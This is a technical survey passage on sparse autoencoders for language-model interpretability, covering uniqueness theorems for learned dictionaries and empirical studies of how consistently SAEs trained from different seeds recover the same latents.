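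Such traps are common in the simplified loss. Suppose an encoder can divide the true atoms among the latents so that at least one latent responds to two or more atoms. Tang and colleagues prove that the loss has a partial minimum with a positive value for every such division. At a partial minimum, we cannot reduce the loss by changing only the encoder or only the decoder while the same latents stay active. Changing both at once might still reduce it, so some of these points may not trap gradient descent. The theorem also does not establish how often a random start leads to a partial minimum.

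The simplification is accurate only for very sparse data. The difference between the simplified loss and the true one is at most C(m(1 − S))², where C is the largest squared error on any input and S is the minimum probability that a given atom is inactive. If every atom is inactive with probability S, then m(1 − S) is the average number of active atoms. When that average is one, the bound equals C, which is too loose to be useful. The bound becomes informative only when most inputs have no active atoms, which is far from the case for an SAE with k = 40.

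Some evidence suggests that real SAEs also get stuck. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. In one, they reinitialised the latents that were never active after 5000 steps, and its final loss was lower. Schnass similarly replaced duplicate atoms on synthetic data.

### An algorithm that provably recovers the atoms

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that an SAE can avoid these problems under certain conditions. In their model, each data vector is a combination of at most k atoms with non-negative coefficients. The number of atoms can exceed the dimension d, but it can grow only polynomially with d. The atoms and codes must also meet conditions that make the dictionary identifiable.

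The bias adaptation algorithm controls how often each latent is active. A latent is active when the inner product of its encoder direction with the centred data vector exceeds a threshold set by its bias. The algorithm adjusts the biases during training so that latents are active rarely, but often enough to keep learning. It uses no L1 penalty, which would shrink the coefficients.

A high threshold helps because the data vectors that pass it contain the latent's closest atom more often than usual, so learning from them moves the latent toward that atom. A high threshold helps for the same reason in Christie and colleagues' method for finding one atom at a time.

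Chen and colleagues assume a network wide enough that every atom has a latent with a good starting direction. They then track how the alignment between latents and atoms grows from step to step, and prove that the algorithm recovers all the true atoms when the data come from the model.

Standard SAE training lacks this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee applies only to a simplified version of the algorithm and to data that follow the model. Two runs could also recover all the atoms and still differ, because a wide network has more latents than there are true atoms, and the extra latents could vary between runs.

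### When must two trained SAEs agree?

We do not know the true atoms of language-model activations or how their coefficients are distributed. Nelson and colleagues therefore compare two trained SAEs with each other, without assuming that a true dictionary exists. One of their theorems shows why agreement between the dictionaries is not enough, and another gives conditions under which both the dictionaries and the codes must nearly agree.

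The first theorem, that some dictionaries allow equally accurate encoders with different supports, uses a dictionary whose atoms all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. For k = 2, the dictionary could contain e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and unit-length atoms along (1, ½) and (½, 1). The point (1, 1) is e₁ + e₂, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two atoms. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so two runs could learn identical atoms but activate different ones for the same point.

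This dictionary is an extreme case because it can reconstruct only k of the d dimensions. The theorem proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but not that trained SAEs have this problem.

The second theorem rules out such dictionaries by requiring an approximate RIP. This version applies the usual RIP inequality, with a constant δ less than 1, to every code on the union of any two supports that the SAE produces on real inputs, rather than to codes on every set of 2k atoms. We can estimate how well a trained SAE meets this condition by sampling inputs, but a sample can miss rare violations.

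Approximate RIP is still a strong condition. It requires the cosine similarity of any two atoms in use to be at most δ in absolute value, even if they are never active on the same input, because both appear in the union of some two supports. Trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite atoms, so δ may have to be close to 1.

The theorem has other conditions too. Each atom must be the only one shared by some two observed supports, as in Garfinkle and Hillar's singleton intersection property. The codes on each support must vary in all k dimensions. The data must be bounded, and both SAEs must reconstruct every input to within a small distance ε. Under these conditions, each atom a of one SAE has a partner a′ in the other, up to sign, with

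‖a − a′‖ ≤ (1 + 2/α) · 4√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²). The constant ζ measures how well the codes on one support spread over its k dimensions, and it is small if they nearly lie in fewer. The codes of the two SAEs also agree to within an error proportional to ε.

The proof extends Hillar and Sommer's approach to approximate reconstructions. It first finds k inputs that share one support in the first SAE and one support in the second. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs to within ε, so the subspaces spanned by the two supports must nearly coincide. The proof then takes two supports of the first SAE that share only the atom a. Approximate RIP ensures that their subspaces are well separated except along a. The corresponding subspaces of the second SAE must therefore also meet near a, and their supports share exactly one atom, which the proof matches to a. The same matching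 then aligns the codes.

After the paper was accepted, its authors formalised the argument in the proof language Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra and found a gap in the first step. Their diversity condition ensured that enough varied inputs shared a support in the first SAE, but not that enough of them also shared one in the second. They replaced it with the requirement that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume, so that enough variety remains when the second SAE divides the inputs among its own supports. Lean now verifies the bounds, assuming such a varied group of inputs is available for each support. An ordinary written proof shows that the new condition provides that group.

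For k = 40, the theorem requires the reconstruction error ε to be at most ζ/152 in the ideal case of δ = 0, and at most about ζ/10,000 for δ = 0.95. If the data have unit length, ε must be at most about 0.007 even with the best possible δ and ζ, and at that limit matched atoms could still be 29 degrees apart. The proof as written guarantees that ζ is positive, but because it has to allow for every support the second SAE might use, the value it guarantees for 4096 latents is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰.

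Trained SAEs are far from meeting even the loosest limit. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs of this size on unit-length activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The mean squared error was 0.166, or a typical distance of 0.41 between an activation and its reconstruction. This is about 60 times the largest error the theorem allows, so the theorem does not guarantee that these SAEs will agree.

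## How far do sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds agree?

When researchers train several SAEs on the same language-model activations and compare them, some find that the runs share less than 2 percent of their latents, and others find that they share more than 90 percent. This range comes partly from differences between the SAEs and partly from different rules for deciding when two latents are the same.

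### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually pair the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm. It always finds the best one-to-one matching, but its running time grows as m³, where m is the number of latents in each run. With 131,000 latents, it took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory in a test by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group.

Song and colleagues measure agreement with the mean matched cosine, which is the average cosine similarity over the matched pairs. Another score is the number of pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They compute one matching from the atoms and another from the encoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both, with a similarity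 above 0.7 in each. They chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99 percent of the latents that have different partners in the two matchings.

A method that takes less compute compares each atom of one run, A, with its nearest neighbour in the other run, B, even if several atoms of A share the same neighbour. This can overstate agreement. Suppose A has atoms at 0 and 10 degrees and B has atoms at 0 and 90 degrees. Both atoms of A are close to B's first atom, so their mean nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.99. The mean matched cosine is only 0.59, because one atom of A has to pair with the atom at 90 degrees. For trained SAEs, the choice of method usually matters little. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same shared fraction with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found a 98 percent overlap between the sets of latents that each method matched.

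With many runs, we can also score each latent separately. Gerasimov and colleagues take one run and, for each of its latents, calculate the fraction of the other runs that contain an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This fraction estimates the probability that the latent reappears in a new run. Its average over all latents is the share of them we would expect to find again in one new run.

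All these measures compare directions. To compare codes, we can run both SAEs on the same text and check whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. If each latent in a pair is active on 100 tokens and they share 80, their overlap is 80 of the 120 tokens on which at least one is active, or 67 percent. A correlation between their activations also accounts for how strongly each one activates.

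The same mean similarity can correspond to very different shared fractions. If half of the matched pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half have 0.65, the mean is 0.80, but only 50 percent of the latents are above the 0.7 threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, the mean would be the same, but the shared fraction would be 100 percent. With a mean of 0.80, the shared fraction can be as low as one third, which happens when a third of the pairs are identical and the rest fall just short of 0.7.

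Adding the encoder condition can lower the figure much further. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48 percent of atoms had a nearest neighbour with similarity above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7 percent of latents met Paulo and Belrose's definition.

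### What would unrelated dictionaries score?

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.035 for d = 512 and 0.029 for d = 768. Matching raises this baseline because it picks the most similar pairs. Among 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would therefore have a mean matched cosine of up to about 0.15.

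In 512 dimensions, the probability that any given pair of random atoms reaches a cosine similarity of 0.7 is below 10⁻⁷⁰. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this with trained dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its own atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

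SAEs can still agree for reasons other than the data, such as a common starting point. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, began from the same random seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but runs with different data orders might agree less.

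### How much do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the outputs of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (feedforward block), using 8 billion tokens of text per run. Only 42 percent of latents were shared between two runs. The matched pairs formed a high-similarity cluster and a low-similarity cluster. Similarity averaged 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they did not.

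An earlier blog post by EleutherAI reported 53 percent for the same model, layer, width and threshold, and the paper does not explain the change. The version published at ICLR in 2026 has the same main figures as Paulo and Belrose's preprint of January 2025. It adds training details, a second interpretability score and a possible reason why TopK SAEs are less stable. TopK is discontinuous because a tiny change in the encoder outputs can replace one active latent with another, and this may make optimisation harder.

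The SAEs that shared only 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, were about four times as wide. The extra width may account for part of the drop, since wider SAEs also agreed less on Pythia-160M. A larger k also reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. Agreement was similar across the middle layers of Pythia-160M but lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, runs agreed more on MLP outputs than on the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output), but on Pythia they did not.

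Lim and colleagues found a much stronger effect of k on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents and d = 512. They called a latent stable if each of two other runs contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The share of stable latents was 64 percent at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and 3 percent at k = 256. At k = 256, only 21 percent of latents were active on at least 100 of 1.31 million test tokens, and only about 16 percent of those were stable. In 512 dimensions, 256 is the largest k for which a generic dictionary has unique codes, so having unique codes did little to make the runs agree.

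Song and colleagues report much higher agreement on Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on residual stream activations after layer 8, using 500 million tokens. For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings with three seeds each and selected the setting with the highest agreement. The best TopK setting was k = 20, with a mean matched cosine of 0.82. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the best TopK SAE had 65,536 latents and k = 80, with a mean of 0.79.

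Part of the difference between 42 percent and 0.82 arises because the first is a percentage of features and the second is an average similarity. Song and colleagues report that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a similarity above about 0.58. If the mean was 0.82, between 54 and 83 percent of the pairs must have been above 0.7. Adding an encoder condition like Paulo and Belrose's would probably have reduced this share.

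However, the different measures do not explain the whole gap. Paulo and Belrose's averages of 0.72 and 0.33 put their overall mean below 0.72, still clearly less than Song and colleagues' 0.82. Song and colleagues used SAEs half as wide and chose k for high agreement, both of which should have raised agreement, but their training was much shorter, which should have lowered it. They also used a different layer and the residual stream instead of MLP outputs, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

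Results can differ greatly even on the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook both trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. In Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs, fewer than 10 percent of atoms had a nearest neighbour with similarity above 0.7 at every k from 40 to 320, compared with 64 percent in Lim and colleagues' SAEs at k = 64. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as wide, but width alone seems unlikely to account for such a large gap, so other details of training probably matter a great deal.

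The table gives the main results for TopK SAEs.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP 6 | 32,768 | Same partner, encoder and atom above 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | About 131,000 | Same partner, encoder and atom above 0.7 | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | Mean matched cosine, k = 20 | 0.82 |
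| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | Mean matched cosine, k = 80 | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | Mean reappearance probability, k = 64 | About 0.75 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 8,192 | Atom at or above 0.7 in both other runs, k = 64 | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 16,384 | Same partner, encoder and atom above 0.7 | Under 2% |

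### Do TopK or L1-trained SAEs agree more?

Paulo and Belrose found that, on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at the same level of sparsity. They also cite two earlier studies in which L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90 percent of their latents, although those SAEs were smaller.

Song and colleagues instead found that TopK SAEs agree more across seeds than standard L1-trained ones. On Pythia-160M, the mean matched cosine was 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for standard ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.57. Song and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent as a result for standard SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs.

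A third comparison, by Gerasimov and colleagues, supports Paulo and Belrose. It compared an L1-trained SAE averaging 62 active latents per token with a TopK SAE with k = 64, both on layer 7 of GPT-2. In the L1-trained SAE, 81 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of other runs, against 52 percent in the TopK SAE. The L1-trained SAE also explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 percent against 89 percent, but this doesn't fully explain its greater stability. When an L1-trained SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with k = 32 both explained about 86 percent of the variance, 76 percent of the L1-trained SAE's latents reappeared that often, against 62 percent of the TopK SAE's.

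The SAEs themselves must have differed, because the choice of measure cannot explain the reversal. If 81 percent of latents have a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95 percent of runs, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine must be at least 0.54, which is higher than Song and colleagues' 0.47 for L1-trained SAEs on Pythia-160M.

Dead latents, which are almost never active, are one likely reason. They receive little or no training signal, so they may stay close to their random starting directions and match other runs no better than chance. Song and colleagues included them in the mean, and their standard SAE had many. If half of its latents were dead and had a similarity of 0.15, while the rest matched at 0.80, the mean would be about 0.47. In Gerasimov and colleagues' L1-trained SAE, only 0.3 percent of latents reappeared in 5 percent of runs or fewer, so few can have been stuck at random directions.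 Their training adds a loss term that gives dead latents a signal.

But dead latents do not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments and less in Song and colleagues'. Yet Song and colleagues found few dead latents in their Gated SAEs.

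Tuning may also have contributed to TopK's higher agreement. On Pythia-160M, agreement was highest at the strongest L1 penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so an even stronger one might have done better. The best k for TopK was likewise the smallest they tried. On Gemma-2-2B, however, both best settings fell between the extremes they tested, and TopK still had higher agreement.

The language model could also matter, since both studies that favour L1 used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. None of the three studies separates the effect of the model from that of the training recipe. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of SAE on both GPT-2 and Pythia, using the same recipe and scoring live latents separately.

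### Do the same latents reappear every time?

Many latents must be much less likely to reappear in another run than the average of 42 percent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and on average about 35 percent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, this figure would be only 1.3 percent.

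The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never have one. Nine runs are too few to be sure, because a latent with a 2 percent chance of reappearing in each run would usually be missing from all eight others.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, and compared the latents of one run with those of the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. Another 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. If every latent had the same 75 percent chance of reappearing, nearly all would reappear in 60 to 82 of the 95 runs,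 and almost none would count as stable or unstable.

The same pattern appeared in other settings, though the proportions varied widely. Gerasimov and colleagues tested TopK SAEs of three widths on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They found that 32 to 68 percent of latents were stable and 0.5 to 47 percent were unstable. On layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing k from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62 to 50 percent and raised the unstable share from 5 to 12 percent.

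Latents that are active more often tend to be more stable. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the mean similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents, which were active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, to 0.96 for the most common, which were active on more than 26,700 per million. These two groups together contained only 160 latents. Most latents were active on between 54 and 1,200 tokens per million and had a mean similarity of 0.84.

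But frequency does not reliably predict whether an individual latent will reappear. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but the number of counterparts did not rise steadily with frequency. Many latents without a counterpart were active more often than latents that every run shared. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen unstable one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

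Lim and colleagues found that a better predictor of stability is crowding, an atom's mean cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A stable latent had a higher crowding score than an unstable one 82 percent of the time. They had expected the opposite, because several similar atoms should give each run more freedom to arrange them differently. Coherence theory also suggests the opposite, since codes are harder to recover when atoms are close together.

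Crowding might have made matches easier to find by chance, since an atom with many close neighbours could match the wrong one. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active. The correlation was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of stable latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth, so crowded latents seem to be matched with their true counterparts. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, which every run represents with many atoms.

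### Do matched latents respond to the same text?

Nelson and colleagues' theorem shows that two SAEs can have identical atoms but use them on different inputs. This seems uncommon among stable latents. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs at k = 64 and k = 128, the median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90. The median was at most 0.03 with the second-best match or with a random latent of similar frequency. This test does not cover unstable latents, because they have no close match.

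Song and colleagues compared the meanings of matched latents. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write a short explanation of each latent from the text that activated it most strongly, then rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. In one highly similar pair, both latents responded to uses of the word "exclude".

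A low cosine similarity does not always mean that the concepts differ, because two latents can respond to the same word even if their atoms add quite different directions to the reconstruction. In one pair from the middle of Song and colleagues' five similarity bands, both latents responded to the word "yellow", and their explanations received a rating of 9. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 could miss such a pair.

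### How much do unstable latents matter?

Latents that appear in only one run can still be easy to interpret, so a single run can miss concepts that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict which passages would activate the latent. The predictions were 72 percent accurate on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Latents shared by more runs had higher scores on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the predictions based on its explanation were 86.5 percent accurate. The latent matched with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

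Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable latents on GPT-2 tend to represent different kinds of patterns. Explanations of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable latents more often mention phrases and grammatical roles. Among explanations with a prediction accuracy above 70 percent, "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

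A latent can have a good explanation without reflecting anything the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the latents still received high interpretability scores, but few were stable from run to run. Agreement between runs distinguished the trained model from the random one much more clearly than interpretability scores did.

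Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of latents in a trained SAE to measure how much each kind of latent contributes. They measured how much of the activations' variance the remaining latents explained, and how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

Unstable latents are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which gave the unstable groups about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Switching off latents also shortens the reconstruction, which could itself harm prediction, so they ran a second version of the experiment that restored the original length.

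Switching off the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while switching off far fewer stable latents did much more damage on both measures. Two runs can therefore disagree about many latents and still agree on most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. This may be because training tends to find an atom from any starting point if that atom greatly reduces the reconstruction error.

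The tests do not cover the 38 percent of latents that were neither stable nor unstable. They also measure only what a trained SAE loses when certain latents are removed, not whether other runs represent the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms span much the same subspace from run to run, which suggests that other runs often do.

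## Are language-model activations sparse and incoherent enough for the theorems?

If two SAEs met every condition of the theorem by Nelson and colleagues, their atoms and codes would agree closely. SAEs from real training runs often disagree, so in those cases at least one condition must fail. The activations may not be sparse enough, the atoms may overlap too much, or some sets of atoms may be close to linearly dependent. A one-pass encoder may also be unable to compute the codes.

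### What can we measure?

The classical theorems place their conditions on the true dictionary, which is unknown for a language model. We can only measure the dictionaries that SAEs learn and how well they fit the activations.

A learned dictionary that passes these tests doesn't prove that a true one exists. For example, 4096 random directions in 768 dimensions overlap very little, even if the activations have no sparse structure. Good scores on other evaluations don't prove this either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

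The uniqueness theorems can't establish whether language-model activations have an exact sparse dictionary, because they assume that one exists. Peng and colleagues say this about their own theorem. They add that its strong conclusion could even count against the assumption, since SAEs learn different features in different settings, but they argue that this variation is compatible with the theorem.

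A failed test is ambiguous too, because an SAE may have missed a true dictionary that would have passed.

### Are activations exactly sparse?

Language-model activations are probably not sparse and incoherent enough for the theorems, at least in dictionaries of a few thousand atoms. Nelson and colleagues trained plain TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4096 latents and k = 40. The mean squared error was 0.166, far more than their theorem allows. The theorem also limits the error on every input, whereas 0.166 is an average.

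Residual error falls slowly as k increases. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for Gemma 3 1B on image captions of 0.277 at k = 32, 0.234 at k = 64 and 0.201 at k = 128, using SAEs with 8,192 latents. The paper describes such residuals as small and uses them to justify assuming sparsity. They may justify assuming approximate sparsity, but the error does not disappear at any reported k.

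However, a large error does not by itself prove that the data aren't sparse. Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data in which each vector combined exactly 40 of 4096 random atoms. The plain TopK SAE had an error of 0.447 on this data, more than twice its error on Pythia, partly because half of the true coefficients were negative.

A better encoder helps distinguish the two explanations. Nelson and colleagues built an SAE that allows negative codes and refines each code in five steps. Its error on the synthetic data was 0.001, so nearly all of the plain SAE's error came from the SAE itself. Its error rose to 0.040 when the synthetic atoms were clustered, which makes the problem harder. On Pythia, the better encoder reduced the error only from 0.166 to 0.148. We would expect a much bigger improvement if Pythia's activations were exactly 40-sparse in some dictionary of 4096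 atoms.

Nelson and colleagues give two other possible explanations for the remaining error. They suspect that training is harder on real activations, and they suggest that their SAEs may be too small. If the true dictionary had a million atoms, an SAE with 4096 latents would leave errors even if every activation were exactly sparse. These experiments therefore can't rule out exact sparsity in a much larger dictionary.

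We can look for missing atoms in an SAE's errors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measures how much of the error vector a linear function of the activation can predict, and treats the predictable part as structure that the dictionary could have captured. On Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained only on clinical text left smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of the error was linearly predictable. So some of the error in general-purpose SAEs seems to come from missing atoms.

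The paper calls the rest of the error nonlinear, but this need not mean that the activations contain nonlinear structure. An encoder that selects the wrong atoms also makes errors that no linear function of the activation can predict.

Some signals in the activations are not sparse. Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates these latents. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The dense signals therefore come from the language model. Some of them track how far a token is from the start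 of its sentence or paragraph, which is useful information at every token.

Dense signals, whose coefficients are nonzero on every token, are a problem for uniqueness because sparsity can't determine their axes, just as it can't determine the axes of the round Gaussian cloud.

### Do the atoms overlap too much?

The dictionary atoms overlap too much for the coherence guarantee to apply. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the guarantee covers at most k = 15 active atoms per activation, even if the atoms overlap as little as the Welch bound allows. Nelson and colleagues used k = 40. To cover that, every pair of atoms would need an absolute cosine similarity below 1/79, or about 0.013. By the Welch bound, 4,096 atoms can't overlap that little in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

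SAEs on larger models have the same problem. Song and colleagues used k = 80 for their SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, but in that model's 2,304 dimensions, the guarantee could hold only up to k = 24.

Trained dictionaries are much further from meeting the condition, because they contain nearly opposite atoms. For each latent, Sun and colleagues looked for another whose encoder and decoder directions both point the opposite way. They multiplied the two cosine similarities, so a perfectly opposite pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. They found the same trend in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the latter of which use a learned activation threshold for each latent.

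A score above 0.9 requires the two atoms to have a cosine similarity below −0.9. One such pair raises the coherence of the whole dictionary above 0.9, so the guarantee covers only k = 1.

Dorrell explains why these pairs form by solving a case where the data vary along one direction. With a small L1 penalty, the best SAE uses one latent if more than half the data points share the minimum value. Otherwise it sets its offset at the median and uses two opposite latents, one for values above the median and one for values below it. Each latent is then active on at most half the data, consistent with the 50 percent ceiling for dense latents. As explained earlier, such pairs need not make codes ambiguous.

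Most other pairs of atoms probably overlap little. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) examines standard SAEs trained on vision models and finds that the cosine similarities between atoms cluster sharply around zero. We therefore can't infer much from the failure of the coherence guarantee about whether typical codes are unique.

Small overlaps can add up when 40 atoms are active together. Mutual coherence doesn't measure this because it depends only on the pair of atoms that overlap most. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore uses the Babel function, which adds up the overlaps between one atom and a group of others. One could also examine the sets of atoms that an SAE uses on real inputs.

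### Are the sets of atoms well conditioned?

Let G be the matrix of inner products between the atoms in a set of size s. Its eigenvalues average 1 because the atoms have unit length. For any code z on these atoms, ‖Az‖² lies between ‖z‖² times the smallest eigenvalue and ‖z‖² times the largest. If an eigenvalue is zero, the atoms are linearly dependent. The RIP constant δ for the set is the largest distance of any eigenvalue from 1.

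Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared distance instead:

R = (1/s) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²

They estimate it on the 2k atoms with the largest absolute encoder outputs for an input, which is 80 atoms when k = 40. They chose these because such atoms tend to point in similar directions and are the most likely to cause problems.

For the plain TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, R was 0.183, compared with about 79/768, or 0.103, for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions. R is the sum of an atom's squared cosine similarities with the other 79, averaged over the set, so the typical cosine similarity between two atoms is √(0.183/79), or about 0.048. For random atoms, it is about 0.036.

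Opposite pairs of atoms probably don't explain the gap in R between 0.103 and 0.183. Three exactly opposite pairs among the 80 atoms would add 0.075, nearly the whole gap, but an SAE that allowed negative codes, and so had no need for such pairs, also had an R of 0.183.

Because R is an average, it can hide a complete failure. Suppose that two of the 80 atoms are identical and all the others are perpendicular to them and to each other. The eigenvalues are then 0, 2 and seventy-eight 1s, so

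R = (1 + 1)/80 = 0.025

This R is far better than 0.183, even though codes are not unique when atoms are duplicated. More generally, if j eigenvalues are zero, the smallest possible R is j/(80 − j), which is 0.176 for j = 12. An R of 0.183 is therefore compatible with as many as 12 zero eigenvalues out of 80.

R gives a lower limit on δ. If R, the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, is 0.183, at least one eigenvalue must be at least √0.183, or about 0.43, away from 1. This is above 0.41, the limit in the well-known theorem on basis pursuit. δ is probably much larger than 0.43. In a random set of 80 atoms, the eigenvalues typically range from about 0.46 to 1.75, so δ is about 0.75 even though R is only 0.103.

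The SAE therefore fails the classical condition, but we don't know whether it uses nearly dependent sets of atoms. We could easily check this for a sample of inputs by computing the smallest eigenvalue of each 80-by-80 matrix.

An SAE's dictionary can be well conditioned even if its atoms are wrong. On the synthetic data with random atoms, the plain TopK SAE had an R of 0.098, about the same as the true dictionary's. But the mean matched cosine between its runs was only 0.61, so they can't all have recovered the true dictionary.

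Another experiment by Nelson and colleagues suggests that conditioning is not the main problem on Pythia. They took dictionaries from different runs, discarded the encoders, and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. They then measured the overlap between the supports, as the number of shared atoms divided by the number that either run used. These are the results for SAEs that allow negative codes:

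| Data | R | Mean matched cosine | Overlap of supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 0.229 | 0.80 | 68% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.183 | 0.87 | 40% |

The Pythia dictionaries were better conditioned and more similar to each other than the synthetic ones, but their supports agreed much less. A likely reason is that the synthetic codes have a clear gap between active and inactive atoms. Nelson and colleagues made each code by drawing 4096 Gaussian numbers, keeping the 40 largest in absolute value and setting the rest to zero, so every active coefficient had an absolute value of at least about 2.6. If real activations have many small coefficients instead, a slight change in the dictionary can change which 40 atoms the solver picks. On this evidence, the lack of exact sparsity is a more serious problem than poor conditioning.

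### Can one encoder pass compute the codes?

A ReLU encoder can compute many sparse codes approximately, but not all of them accurately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses the example of two features that share one dimension. With atoms 1 and −1, the activation is x = z₁ − z₂, where the coefficients z₁ and z₂ are non-negative and independent and have equal variance. A linear encoder can explain at most half of the variance of each coefficient. A ReLU encoder can output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which are both correct unless the two features are active together. As the features become rarer, its unexplained share of the variance approaches zero. But if both coefficients equal 1, x is zero and both outputs are wrong. The average accuracy can therefore be very high even though some codes are lost completely.

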